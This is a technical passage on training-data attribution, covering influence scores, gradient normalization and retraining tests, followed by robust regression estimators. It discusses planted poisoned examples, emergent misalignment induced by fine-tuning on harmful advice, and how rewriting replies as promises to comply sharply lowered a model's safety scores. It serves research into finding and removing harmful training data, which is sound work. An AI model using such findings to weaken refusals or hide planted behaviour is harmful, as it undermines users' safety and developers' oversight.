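Gradient length can also hide examples that matter. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, trained networks on 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros misclassified handwritten digits about half the time, while those trained with them classified every test zero as an airplane. The zeros clearly caused this behavior, yet no standard influence method consistently ranked them among the five most influential training examples for a test zero, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

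The networks had learned the zeros so well that their loss was often several orders of magnitude lower than that of the photographs. If $a$ is the model's output before it becomes a probability, the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla L(z,\theta)=\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,\nabla a .$$

In logistic regression, the first factor is $p-y$, which approaches zero as the model fits the example. Confidently learned examples therefore have small gradients and seem unimportant, even when the model learned the behavior from them. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the *low-loss penalty*. They prove that a lower loss always means a smaller first factor for models with one output and common losses such as the logistic loss.

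Their remedy is *renormalized influence*, which replaces each gradient with a vector of length 1 in the same direction:

$$\tilde I_f(z)=-\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\rVert}.$$

Renormalization requires less computation than relative influence, which needs a separate inverse-Hessian calculation for every training example. After renormalization, the top five examples were consistently zeros, and a measure of how well the ranking separated zeros from photographs improved by a factor of up to 25. The most successful method summed gradient cosines from several points during training, including early ones when the networks fitted the zeros less closely.

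Xie and colleagues found the opposite error in a diffusion model trained on a similar mixture of 5,000 images of airplanes and 200 of zeros. The zeros had long gradients, so the unnormalized scores often wrongly attributed generated airplanes to them. Normalization corrected this error too.

### Normalization in language models

Chang and colleagues tested normalization by running their scoring method with and without it. For 5,415 facts, they searched two collections for influential training text. They measured the results by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first passage that states the fact. They also trained the finished eight-billion-parameter model for one more step on each of the top ten passages separately, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

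| Collection searched | Gradient length | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | original | 0.064 | 0.35 |
| 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | scaled to 1 | 0.266 | 0.65 |
| 365 million web passages | original | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| 365 million web passages | scaled to 1 | 0.252 | 1.95 |

Normalization made the larger difference for web passages, probably because long, irrelevant texts had headed the unscaled lists there.

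The rise in probability is surprising because the extra training step does not limit how much a passage changes the rest of the model. In theory, a score that penalizes large overall changes should therefore do worse on this measure. Chang and colleagues concluded that normalization removes noise from the scores. The test may also favor normalized scores, since its optimizer, Adafactor, normally caps the size of each update, and a passage then gains little from a long gradient.

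Several recent studies, including that of Sindlinger and colleagues, routinely normalize. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source attribution library that offers optional normalization and turns it on in an example configuration for TrackStar. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) instead treats original and unit-length gradients as two separate representations of an example.

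### What a cosine still picks up

Normalization can replace a bias toward long texts with a bias toward short ones. When Sindlinger and colleagues examined the top ten sentences for factual queries, 22% had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They blame normalization, because a single mention of a name makes up most of the gradient of such a short text. Repetitive texts can also score well. In one of Chang and colleagues' queries, the model was asked which language the word "Présent" belongs to and wrongly answered "English". One of the top results was a page that repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" many times.

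The direction of a gradient also reflects the form of a text, sometimes more than its subject. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true or false, multiple choice and structured text. After correcting for noise, they found that the average cosine between gradients was near 0.4 for different benchmarks in the same format, and near zero for the same benchmark in different kinds of format. They also examined LESS, which selects fine-tuning data by cosine so that long answers do not dominate. When the target was a multiple-choice test, LESS selected single-letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the available data. For a query about a refusal, cosines might favor any reply that opens with a stock apology, whatever the request.

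Dividing a document's total gradient by its length also leaves the low-loss penalty in place within the document, because it scales every token's contribution by the same factor. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that the usual gradient for a token with probability $p$ is $1-p$ times the gradient of its negative log-odds. Other things being equal, a token predicted with probability 0.99 therefore contributes a fiftieth as much as one predicted with probability 0.5, even if it states the fact in question.

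To test this, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents the model had learned each fact from. When the facts were made-up functions, both methods that used unit-length gradients recovered fewer than 35% of the right documents. Dropping the factor $1-p$ from every token moved one correct document from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12. On a separate collection of real facts, they removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. Removing the documents ranked highest by TRAK without the factor lowered accuracy by 40%, while removing those ranked highest by standard TRAK lowered it by 8%.

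### What normalization discards

A normalized score no longer estimates the leave-one-out effect. In the three earlier logistic-regression examples, which had equally unusual inputs, each gradient is $(p-y)x$, so dividing by the square root of self-influence cancels the size of $p-y$.

| Example | Estimated effect of deletion | Plain score | Relative influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently right | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
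| At the boundary | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Confidently wrong | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

Deleting the mislabelled example would change the behavior about a hundred times as much as deleting the one the model confidently gets right, but relative influence ranks them equally. If a mistaken refusal to explain how to boil an egg had caused the model to refuse the balloon question, normalization could make that example hard to find among correctly labelled refusals with similar inputs.

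Normalized scores also can't be added up to predict the effect of removing a group, because each is divided by a different number. Quirke and colleagues compared summed scores with the results of retraining a small language model on 400 subsets of its fine-tuning data. The average rank correlation was 0.184 for TrackStar, which normalizes, and 0.257 for EK-FAC, which does not. TrackStar also compressed its gradients heavily, so normalization may not be the reason for the gap.

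In neural networks, though, the unnormalized score is a poor estimate of the leave-one-out effect, so removing noise may matter more than keeping the right formula. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained networks on ordinary photographs, with no planted examples, then removed the top-ranked images for individual predictions and retrained. The normalized rankings did at least as well as the originals at every fraction removed.

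Normalization only partly helps with masking. The handwritten zeros had low losses because there were 150 of them, and renormalization made them visible again. But the scores still don't measure how much the group matters. For example, a linear regression might have one coefficient that applies only to requests in Welsh. Every Welsh request has the label 1, and training adds a small penalty of $0.05\,\theta^2$ on that coefficient. The scores for a Welsh query then depend on the number of identical Welsh examples as follows.

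| Welsh examples | Effect of deleting all | Plain score of each | Divided by gradient length | Divided by √self-influence | Divided by parameter change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.083 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.0038 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.00004 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1 |

The plain score falls almost to zero as copies are added, because each copy lowers the residual and adds curvature. All three normalized scores cancel the residual, but the first two still fall as the curvature rises. The third stays at 1 whether the group has one member or 50. In the earlier example of a line through the origin, normalization cannot rank the points, because with a single coefficient every cosine is 1 or −1.

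### Which score to use

A developer looking for mislabelled examples should generally start with the unnormalized score, corrected for leverage where possible. Normalization would hide examples that distort the model's answers to many queries, which are the ones the developer wants to find. Planted data are an exception. If the model has learned a group of poisoned examples well, their gradients will be small, and a normalized score is more likely to find them.

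Relative influence is better for explaining a single answer. When Barshan and colleagues' network mistook a red truck for a car, relative influence listed several red cars of a similar shape, which suggests why the network made the mistake. They also thought that people working with flawed data might want to see both lists. In their survey, Hammoudeh and Lowd similarly warn that gradient length has a significant effect on training, even though existing estimators often give it too much weight.

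Reporting the cosine next to the self-influence preserves both kinds of information, because the ordinary score is their product:

$$|I_f(z)|=\sqrt{s(z)}\times|\text{cosine}|\times\text{a constant for the query}.$$

An example with high self-influence and a low cosine probably affects many queries, so a developer should check it for errors. An example with a high cosine and low self-influence is related to the query, but the model may have learned it thoroughly, or the training set may contain many similar examples.

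## Does removing the top-scored examples change the behavior?

In a fine-tuning set that contained only bad advice, removing the top-scored fifth of the examples and retraining lowered the share of harmful replies from about 45% to 40%, while removing a random fifth barely changed it. In larger and more varied training sets, removing the top-scored examples has often had no more effect than removing random ones. Rewriting the top-scored examples changes the behavior much more but is weaker evidence that the originals caused it.

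### The retraining test

A *retraining test* removes or keeps training examples based on their scores, retrains the model from the same starting point, and measures the behavior. Any change to the data alters the model somewhat, so the result means little without comparisons.

The most basic comparison is to remove the same number of random examples, which shows how much of the change comes from having less data. A smaller set also means less training, since removing a fifth of the examples cuts the parameter updates in a single pass by a fifth. Researchers can rule out this effect by repeating some of the remaining examples until the number of steps matches the original run.

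Retraining also gives different results from run to run, because the starting values of any new parameters and the order of the examples vary. Yu and colleagues selected facts that one model answered correctly, then retrained with a new random seed and nothing removed. The new model answered only about 86% of them correctly. If they had compared their filtered models with the original, they would have wrongly attributed this drop of about 14% to the removed documents. They therefore used a retrained model as the baseline, though several runs per condition would be better.

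A content classifier provides another comparison. It rates each example by its text alone, without using the model that the developer wants to explain. If removing the examples it rates most harmful works as well as removing those with the highest influence scores, the developer doesn't need influence scores.

### A fifth of the bad advice

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as faulty code or wrong medical advice, can make it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Paulo and colleagues asked whether all the harmful examples contribute equally to it. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, separately on 5,900 examples from each of three collections of wrong or unsafe advice, about cars, careers and education. They then asked the model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and sampled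 ten replies to each. A second language model graded the replies from 0 to 9, and grades below 3 counted as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of the replies were aligned.

To compute the scores, they sampled replies from the fine-tuned model and compared each grade with the average for its question. If $s_{qk}$ is the grade of reply $r_{qk}$ to question $q$, and $\bar s_q$ is the average grade, their behavior function amounts to

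$$f(\theta)=\sum_{q,k}(\bar s_q-s_{qk})\,\log p_\theta(r_{qk}\mid q).$$

Raising $f$ makes the worse replies more likely and the better ones less likely. Features that all the replies share, such as being in English, largely cancel out.

For career advice, removing a fifth of the examples had these effects:

| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | almost unchanged |
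| Top-scored 20% | about 40% |
| Lowest-scored 20% | almost 55% |
| 20% that a classifier rated most harmful | no significant change |
| 20% that a classifier rated least harmful | about 47% |

Each filtering condition had 12 runs, one for each combination of four sets of starting values and three data orders. If the 440 replies in a run were independent, sampling alone would give a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points for one run and 0.7 for the average of 12. A drop of 5 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although differences between runs add some uncertainty.

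The classifier was WildGuard, which detects harmful requests and replies. It labelled all of the bad advice unsafe, so Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples by its log-probabilities, which its designers had not calibrated for that purpose. They also tried a mixture of half good and half bad advice, where the task was closer to the one WildGuard was designed for. On this mixture, it ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 92% for influence scores based on EK-FAC. Yet removing the examples chosen by EK-FAC lowered misalignment slightly more than removing those chosen by WildGuard, so the influence scores must have contained some information about which bad examples mattered.

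Repeating examples to keep the number of training steps constant hardly changed the result, and neither did computing the scores from only half of the test questions. Training loss and example length predicted little. EK-FAC did only slightly better than plain gradient similarity, which takes much less compute.

Paulo and colleagues compared gradients by their cosine instead of their dot product, which they describe as a departure from the usual influence formula. Their experiments therefore support normalized scores but don't test raw ones.

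The top-scored career advice tended to be blatantly wrong. One top-scored reply tells a customer service worker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. A low-scored reply recommends a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience. Ratings of wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with the scores, but choosing examples by those ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by score. *Concept Influence* (2026), which also filtered the data and retrained, likewise found that some harmful examples matter more than others.

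### Keeping a few examples instead of removing them

Paulo and colleagues also ran the reverse test, training only on small subsets of the data. A random 5%, or 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than the full set. The top-scored 5% produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, and even the lowest-scored 5% produced a rate of about 20%.

One pass through 1% of the data (59 examples) was too little training to have much effect. When the researchers repeated each set of examples to match the number of updates in a full run, training on the top 1% recovered most of the misalignment, while training on the bottom 1% added hardly any.

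Training on 59 examples was nearly enough to produce the behavior, but removing the top 1,180 lowered it by only about 5 of its 45 points. This can happen because the examples can substitute for one another, which is the redundancy that causes masking. A developer who only removed examples would therefore underestimate what the top 1% can do, while training only on those examples would lead them to overestimate how much the full model relied on them.

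Paulo and colleagues tested whether examples between the extremes of the ranking also differed in importance. They sorted the examples by score, divided them into ten equal bins, and trained a model on each. The top bin gave a misalignment rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth, and the bottom bin about 20 points below. In between, the rate generally rose with the score, though not at every step. Importance in this data set therefore varied gradually, since the other nine bins would have given about the same rate if a few decisive examples had been in the top bin and the rest had been alike.

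Part of the difference reflects how well the models learned to give bad advice. After training on the lowest-scored 20%, the rate of harmful replies to questions within the narrow subject fell from about 95% to just under 80%. Some of the top-scored examples may just teach the narrow task better, without being especially likely to spread harm to other subjects.

### Scores from another model

The same filtering worked on ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families. In every case, removing the top-scored 20% left less misalignment than removing the lowest-scored 20%, though the gap was sometimes smaller than for OLMo.

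Scores from one model were less useful for filtering another's data. For car advice, the rank correlation between most pairs of models was between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and education advice it was sometimes negative. Scores from two runs of the same model typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Models from the same family didn't clearly agree more than models from different families. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, for example, filtering the seven-billion-parameter model's data with scores from the 14-billion-parameter model produced only half the gap that its own scores did. A developer who uses scores from a small, inexpensive model to filter data for a large one would probably lose much of the effect.

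### Larger and more varied training sets

Luo and colleagues ran a harder test on 64,000 examples from the Tülu 3 instruction collection to find which ones teach a model to abstain, or decline questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to score the examples for four models with one to seven billion parameters. They then took the 1,600 highest-scored and the 1,600 lowest-scored examples, each 2.5% of the data, and either deleted them or doubled their weight.

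According to the scores, deleting the highest-scored examples should have reduced abstention, and doubling their weight should have increased it. But the effects fluctuated during training, sometimes went in the wrong direction, and were not reliably larger than those of random examples. Changing the number of examples to 800 or 3,200 did not help.

The results for safety refusals, which came from the largest model, were no better. On all five benchmarks of harmful requests, deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal reduced the safety score less than deleting random examples did. Tülu 3 contains curated safety examples, so the model could presumably learn to refuse from those that remained.

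*Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (Rosser and Lee, 2026) reports the same problem across a wider range of behaviors. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an intermediate version of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviors, including a liberal lean, presenting both sides of a question, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples using several methods, including EK-FAC, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations (a *probe*), and a language model judge, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For every behavior except refusal, removing the top-ranked examples generally reduced the behavior no more than removing random ones. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model validate feelings less often.

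Most of the behaviors also appeared when Rosser and Lee trained only on coding problems. They suspect that the model had already learned these behaviors as part of acting like an assistant, and that almost any chat-style training brought them out. If so, no small group of fine-tuning examples is responsible, and even a perfect ranking could not identify one.

Refusal did not increase after training on coding problems alone. Removing examples chosen by the probe or the judge reduced refusal, and adding such examples to the coding problems restored it. Luo and colleagues found weak effects. Rosser and Lee may have found stronger ones because they removed at least four times as large a share of the data and their most effective methods looked for refusals directly.

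Influence scores also did poorly on a task with a known answer. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, which gave a misalignment rate of 18.7%. They then used each method to choose half of the mixture to remove.

| Method | Risky examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
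| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

EK-FAC removed more of the risky examples than the activation method, but left twice as much misalignment. This fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that harmful examples differ in importance, though EK-FAC seems to have failed to remove the important ones. The comparison appears to rest on one run per method, so the small gap between EK-FAC and random removal is uncertain.

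Several differences could explain why Paulo and colleagues had more success. They normalized their gradients, but the formula Luo and colleagues give does not include this step. They removed 20% of the data instead of 2.5%. Their model also learned the behavior from the fine-tuning set itself, where every example pushed the model toward it to some degree. No study has varied these conditions one at a time.

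### Rewriting the same examples

Luo and colleagues next kept the selected instructions but replaced the replies, either with a statement that the model could not answer, to encourage abstention, or with a promise to comply, to discourage it. The effects were now large and in the intended direction. The seven-billion-parameter model originally abstained on 47% of unanswerable questions. This rose to 60% when they rewrote the highest-scored examples and 63% when they rewrote the lowest-scored, but only to 50% when they rewrote random examples.

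They repeated the experiment with safety refusals. The table shows their average results over the five benchmarks of harmful requests, where a higher score means a safer model. Without any intervention, the average was 0.81.

| Change to 1,600 examples | Highest-scored | Lowest-scored | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Weight doubled | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rewritten as refusals | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
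| Rewritten as promises to comply | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Much of the effect in the last row does not come from attribution. When Luo and colleagues inserted promises to comply into random examples, the score still fell from 0.81 to 0.55. Choosing the highest-scored examples instead lowered it by another 0.09, and choosing the lowest-scored ones worked no better than choosing at random.

Rewriting a reply can also show that the new reply strongly affects the model, but this doesn't imply that the old one did, as Luo and colleagues note. In their tests on abstention, ranking by the size of the score while ignoring its sign worked about as well as using the full score. The scores seem to have identified instructions where abstaining was a plausible response, without reliably showing whether the original replies had encouraged or discouraged it. For example, one low-scored instruction asks whether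 two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the original reply offered a vague comparison where an admission of ignorance would fit naturally.

For a developer who only wants to change the behavior, this may be enough. Examples selected using the one-billion-parameter model's ranking were also effective for the three other models, so transfer between models may be less of a problem for rewriting than for filtering. But the rewritten refusals probably also make a model less willing to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as one about blowing up a balloon. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the highest-scored examples, the score on XSTest, a benchmark that includes such requests, fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

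### Are the top-scored examples the right ones?

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so some researchers instead check whether the top-scored examples are the ones they would expect. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. For Llama, the mix included 230 harmless examples, and the success rate of harmful requests rose to 90%, compared with 0.5% after harmless training alone, so the 20 harmful examples were clearly responsible as a group.

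Influence methods often failed to find the harmful examples. When half of the examples were harmful, the top-scored example was harmful for 83% to 95% of the test requests. When only 8% were harmful, the figure for Llama was between 0.1% and 7.3%, worse than picking at random. For a reply about insider trading, two of the methods ranked an explanation of linear regression first. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts, which involves no gradients, found a harmful example 98% of the time.

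Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failure. The first is that damping overwhelms the Hessian. They argue that if the Hessian has curvature in only a few directions, then

$$(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\approx \tfrac{1}{\lambda}I,$$

which turns the influence function into plain gradient similarity. But this holds only if the curvature is also small compared with $\lambda$. In a direction with curvature 10 and damping of 0.1, the approximation is too large by a factor of about 100, and training gradients lie mostly in the curved directions. Their results do support the conclusion in this case, since methods with and without the Hessian performed about equally.

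Their second reason is that the scores' accuracy fluctuated during fine-tuning, so it is unclear which version of the model to use. The third is that changes in parameters do not correspond to changes in behavior. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far, but only the harmful data made the model obey harmful requests. This is a sound objection to measuring influence by the length of a parameter change, but it applies less to the full influence function, which also accounts for the direction of the change.

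Li and colleagues also retrained on the examples each method selected. On emotion and grammar tasks, the examples selected by influence produced less accurate models than those selected by representation similarity. On arithmetic, the examples selected by every method worked about as well as the full data.

### Withholding a property from pretraining

Sindlinger and colleagues compared models trained with and without the sentences that carry a chosen property, using the GPT-2 design and up to 5.6 billion tokens. For words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative, the largest model chose the correct sentence 86% of the time when trained on the full data and 54% when trained without those sentences. The model had evidently learned this rule from them.

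Facts were harder to isolate. Removing the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, and some that mentioned only one, lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy from 20.5% to 17.3%. Of 3,221 facts with enough support in the data, the full model recalled only 261 that the filtered model did not.

Sindlinger and colleagues scored only the test items that one model got right and the other got wrong. They ranked each sentence by how much more it influenced the correct statement than a nearly identical wrong one. The table shows how many of the top ten sentences had the property, using the best influence method in each case.

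| Property | Share of top ten carrying it |
|---|---|
| "There are" followed by a quantity ("few cars") | up to 86% |
| Word order in certain questions | up to 51% |
| "Anymore" and similar words | up to 51% |
| "Himself", "herself" and similar words | up to 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% |

A simple word search found sentences with "himself" or "herself" every time, because the test sentences contain those words. For facts, the search did worse than influence scores under this ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the rankings would vary.

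Many of the remaining top sentences were related to the property without containing it. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", since both link a pronoun to "boy". Whether its high score is a mistake depends on whether the sentence affects the model.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) tested this for 15 grammatical constructions, with five models for each. In all 75 pairs, the model retrained without the most influential sentences that did not contain the construction was less accurate than the model trained without a matched random group. For two constructions, removing only the top 20,000 sentences still reduced accuracy more than random removal did, but by a smaller margin. These are the clearest successes for targeted removal, and a relevance check would have counted many of the removed sentences as errors.

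A ranking of training examples can look wrong to a reader and still predict how the model will change when it is retrained without the top-ranked ones. When Yu and colleagues removed every document annotated as a source for 50 real facts, accuracy fell by only 9 percentage points. Removing the documents chosen by their better influence methods lowered accuracy more, although most of those documents were not annotated sources.

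### A concept that survived removal

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, studied an image classifier's internal representations rather than its outputs. They trained ResNet-18 networks on a tenth of ImageNet, roughly 128,000 photographs, and used probes to test whether a hidden layer represented two concepts, snakes and a visual transition from fine detail to a smooth area. They then removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images that TRAK scored highest for each concept and retrained the networks. The probes were as accurate as before, so no small set of images seemed critical to either concept.

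However, the test was not very sensitive. After retraining each network, Konz and colleagues trained a new probe on the original concept images, including any they had removed from the network's training data. The probe might therefore still recognize snakes even if the network had learned only general features, such as scales and curves. For the other concept, they measured accuracy on just 20 images, so one error changed the result by 5 percentage points. The scores were also similar across most images of a concept, so removing a few was unlikely to have a large effect.

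### From a fifth of the data to a handful

The 5-point drop after removing 1,180 of 5,900 examples of bad advice could come mostly from the top six, which make up 0.1% of the 5,900, or be spread over all 1,180. Removing only the six might not settle this either. With 12 runs per condition, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1 point from sampling alone, so the six would have to account for about 2 points, or 40% of the drop, to stand out. Detecting an effect of 0.1 points would take about 400 times as many runs, unless the researchers used a less noisy measure than the share of bad replies, such as the log-probabilities of fixed replies.

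The models trained on random subsets are more informative about small groups of examples. A random 5% of the data has a 74% chance of leaving out all six of any given six examples, but training on these subsets produced at least as much misalignment as training on the full set. The average misalignment rate therefore cannot have depended on any one handful of examples.

This may not apply to a single refusal. All the examples in that experiment gave the same kind of bad advice, so others could easily replace any that were removed. The rate also averages over 44 questions, so it could hide a large change on one of them. If only a few training examples concern explosions, those few could determine how a model responds to the balloon question while having almost no effect on its overall refusal rate. To find out, a developer would have to remove those few examples, retrain several times, and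 measure the log-odds of refusing that question, then compare the results with those from removing random groups of the same size.

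## Which robust estimators limit the pull of a few points, and at what cost?

A robust estimator follows the bulk of the data and limits how far a few examples can move the fit. Clipping large residuals is enough for most wrong labels, but extreme inputs and clusters of outliers require stronger methods, which use good data less efficiently and often take more computation. They can also suppress a rare example that is the model's only source for a behavior the developer wants.

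### Bounded influence and breakdown

In the earlier set of ten measurements, the outlier of 110 pulled the mean from 10 to 20, but the median is 10. If the outlier were 1,000,010, the mean would rise to 100,010 and the median would still be 10. An estimator has *bounded influence* if a tiny amount of contamination can have only a limited effect on it, whatever value the contamination takes. The mean fails this test because its influence function, $y-\hat\theta$, grows with $y$. For the median $m$ of a large sample, the influence function is

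$$\frac{\operatorname{sign}(y-m)}{2\,p(m)},$$

where $p(m)$ is the density of the data at the median. It depends only on which side of the median the point falls, which is also a reason to use medians when combining scores across prompts.

Bounded influence concerns small amounts of contamination, while the *breakdown point* measures how much contamination an estimator can withstand. *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971) defined the breakdown point for very large samples. *Least Median of Squares Regression* (Rousseeuw, 1984) used a version for finite samples, which is the smallest share of examples that can push the estimate arbitrarily far if replaced by arbitrary values. In a sample of ten, one bad measurement is enough to do this to the mean, but the median takes five. In large samples, the breakdown point is 0% for the mean and 50% for the median. No sensible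 estimator has a breakdown point above 50%, because when most of the data is bad, there may be no way to tell which part is good.

Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups"*, recalled introducing the breakdown point to show how far the linear approximation behind an influence function remains useful. As a rule of thumb, the approximation is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. For the median, it is very accurate up to about 12% contamination. Least squares has a breakdown point of zero, so the rule gives it no safe range.

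Robust estimators lose some precision when the data are clean. Statisticians measure this loss by *efficiency*, which is the smallest achievable variance divided by the estimator's own variance. On normally distributed data, the median has an efficiency of 64%, so it needs about 1.6 times as many measurements as the mean to be equally precise. But the mean quickly loses this advantage when the data are contaminated. *Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1973) reports that with 10% contamination the mean's efficiency falls to about 70%, below the median's, while a 6% trimmed mean stays above about 95% over the whole range considered. Mild protection can therefore require little loss of precision.

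### Huber weights

The statistician Peter Huber extended this kind of compromise to regression. An *M-estimator* replaces the squared residual with another function $\rho$ and minimizes $\sum_i\rho(r_i)$, where $r_i$ is the residual of example $i$. Huber's function is quadratic for small residuals and a straight line for large ones, so its derivative stops growing at a threshold $k$:

$$\psi(r)=\min(k,\max(r,-k)).$$

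At the minimum, $\sum_i\psi(r_i)\,x_i=0$. Dividing $\psi(r_i)$ by $r_i$ turns this into the equation for weighted least squares,

$$\sum_i w_i\,r_i\,x_i=0,\qquad w_i=\min\left(1,\frac{k}{|r_i|}\right).$$

The weights depend on the residuals of the fit, but the fit also depends on the weights. *Iteratively reweighted least squares* therefore starts from an ordinary fit, computes the weights, refits with them, and repeats until the coefficients settle. The threshold is usually about 1.5 times an estimate of the noise, which the program also has to update.

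In the earlier example of a line through the origin, with 100 points at $(1,1)$ and one at $(10,0)$, least squares gives a slope of 0.50. With the threshold set at 1, the odd point's residual of −5 gets a weight of 0.2, which raises the slope to $100/120=0.83$. The next rounds give 0.893 and 0.899, and the slope settles at 0.90. At that slope, the hundred ordinary points pull upward with a total strength of $100\times(1-0.90)=10$, and the odd point pulls downward with the same strength, since its clipped residual has size 1 and its input is 10.

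Five points at $(10,0)$ pull with a combined strength of 50, so the slope falls to 0.50. That is better than the 0.167 from least squares, but clipping limits each point's pull separately, so the pulls still add up.

A single point at $(100,0)$ is enough to make Huber's estimator fail. The fitted slope is 0.0099, exactly as with least squares. The point's residual is again only −0.99, which is under the threshold, so the point keeps its full weight. The ordinary points also have residuals of size 0.99, so any weight that depends only on residual size would treat them and the outlier alike, and reweighting would never move the fit away from the least-squares line. This is why Huber's estimator still has a breakdown point of zero in regression.

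### Weights for extreme inputs

*Generalized M-estimators* also limit leverage, an example's control over its own fit. Colin Mallows proposed multiplying each example's score by a weight that depends on its inputs:

$$\sum_i v(x_i)\,\psi(r_i)\,x_i=0 .$$

With $v(x)=\min(1,1/|x|)$, neither $v(x)\,x$ nor $\psi$ exceeds 1 in absolute value, so no example can pull with a strength greater than 1. The point at $(100,0)$ now pulls with strength 1 against the hundred others, and the slope is 0.99.

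| Estimator | One point at (10, 0) | Five points at (10, 0) | One point at (100, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.0099 |
| Huber | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.0099 |
| Huber with Mallows weights | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Least trimmed squares | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Mallows weights ignore the label, so they also downweight good data. A point at $(10,10)$ lies on the line and, if the noise is the same everywhere, carries as much information about the slope as 100 points at $x=1$. The weight cuts its score to a tenth, which raises the variance of the estimated slope by about two-thirds when the other data are 100 points at $x=1$. Fred Schweppe's alternative, $\sum_i v(x_i)\,\psi\big(r_i/v(x_i)\big)\,x_i=0$, lowers the clipping threshold for extreme inputs. The point at $(10,10)$ would then keep its full weight as long as its residual stayed below 0.1, while the one at $(10,0)$ would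 be clipped as much as before.

Neither version tolerates many outliers when there are many coefficients. According to Rousseeuw, the breakdown point of the generalized M-estimators then in use was at most $1/(p+1)$ for $p$ coefficients. This limit is 50% for one coefficient, which is why they do so well in the table, but 9% for ten and 0.2% for 512.

### Least trimmed squares and MM-estimators

Rousseeuw demonstrated the problem with 30 points scattered closely around the line $y=x+2$ and a cluster of 20 bad points far to the right. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47, and Huber's estimator and both generalized versions gave almost the same line. The largest least-squares residuals belonged to good points, so deleting points by residual would have removed good ones first. Because of masking, downweighting fails here too, since the cluster has already pulled the fit toward itself when the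 weights are computed.

Rousseeuw's solution was to judge a fit only by the examples it fits best. *Least median of squares* minimizes the median squared residual, and on these data it gave a slope of 0.97. A closely related method, *least trimmed squares*, minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{h} r^2_{(i)},$$

where $r^2_{(1)}\le r^2_{(2)}\le\cdots$ are the squared residuals in order and $h$ is slightly more than half of $n$. With five points at $(10,0)$ and 100 at $(1,1)$, $h$ is 53. A slope of 1 fits 53 of the ordinary points perfectly, so the sum is zero and the odd points have no say. The result would be the same with 99 odd points. In general, as *Least sum of squares of trimmed residuals regression* (2022) notes, the breakdown point can reach $(\lfloor(n-p)/2\rfloor+1)/n$, or about 50%, the highest possible for regression estimators that respond in the usual way when a linear trend is added to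 the labels.

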